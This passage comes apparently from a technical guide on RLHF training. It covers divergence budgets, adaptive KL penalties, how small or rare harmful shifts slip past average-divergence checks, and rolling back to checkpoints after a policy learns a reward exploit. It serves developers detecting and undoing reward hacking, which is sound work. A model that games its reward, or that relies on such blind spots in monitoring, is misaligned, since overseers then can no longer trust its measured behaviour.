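A divergence budget sets a maximum distance from the starting model. The simplest version ends the run when the policy reaches that distance. Developers can choose the limit from a pilot run by finding the divergence at which the true reward peaked. Most of the work is in doing the pilot run and collecting the judgements it needs.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a softer version, an adaptive penalty that adjusts β to hold the policy near a target divergence. Lambert points out that runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. TRL has since removed its adaptive controller.

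An adaptive penalty does not limit total drift if the reference moves. When drift is measured from the latest reference, the target applies only to the distance travelled since the last refresh. Measuring drift from the starting model instead would raise β when total drift exceeds the target, but a stronger penalty towards a recent reference would only slow the policy's drift. To pull the policy back towards the starting model, the penalty itself has to use that model as its reference.

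A budget can also stop useful learning, because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Yet it can allow harmful changes that need little divergence. If a harmful answer rises from 1% to 5% of responses, the divergence is only 0.04 nats. A change confined to rare prompts is even harder to detect. Suppose one prompt in a thousand now always produces an answer that the starting model gave one time in a million. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.014. Recording the highest per-prompt divergences as well as the average would reveal this change if the sample included the prompt. Detecting the rise from 1% to 5% requires a test for that specific behaviour.

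### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

When a test reveals damage, developers can go back to a checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from before the problem began. This undoes the change completely, including effects nobody measured, but it also loses the training done since that checkpoint. Keeping checkpoints also requires storage. Saving a seven-billion-parameter model at each of 25 refreshes takes 350 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, not counting the optimiser's state.

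A clean checkpoint is hard to identify because an exploit may have started to spread long before the true reward fell. Developers therefore need to check earlier checkpoints for the exploit. Before restarting, they also need to restore a reference as old as the chosen checkpoint and to correct the reward, because the policy will probably relearn the exploit if the reward stays the same.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score introduces a smaller error. If 25 checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest measured win rate will typically be about seven points too high by chance. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer estimate of its quality.
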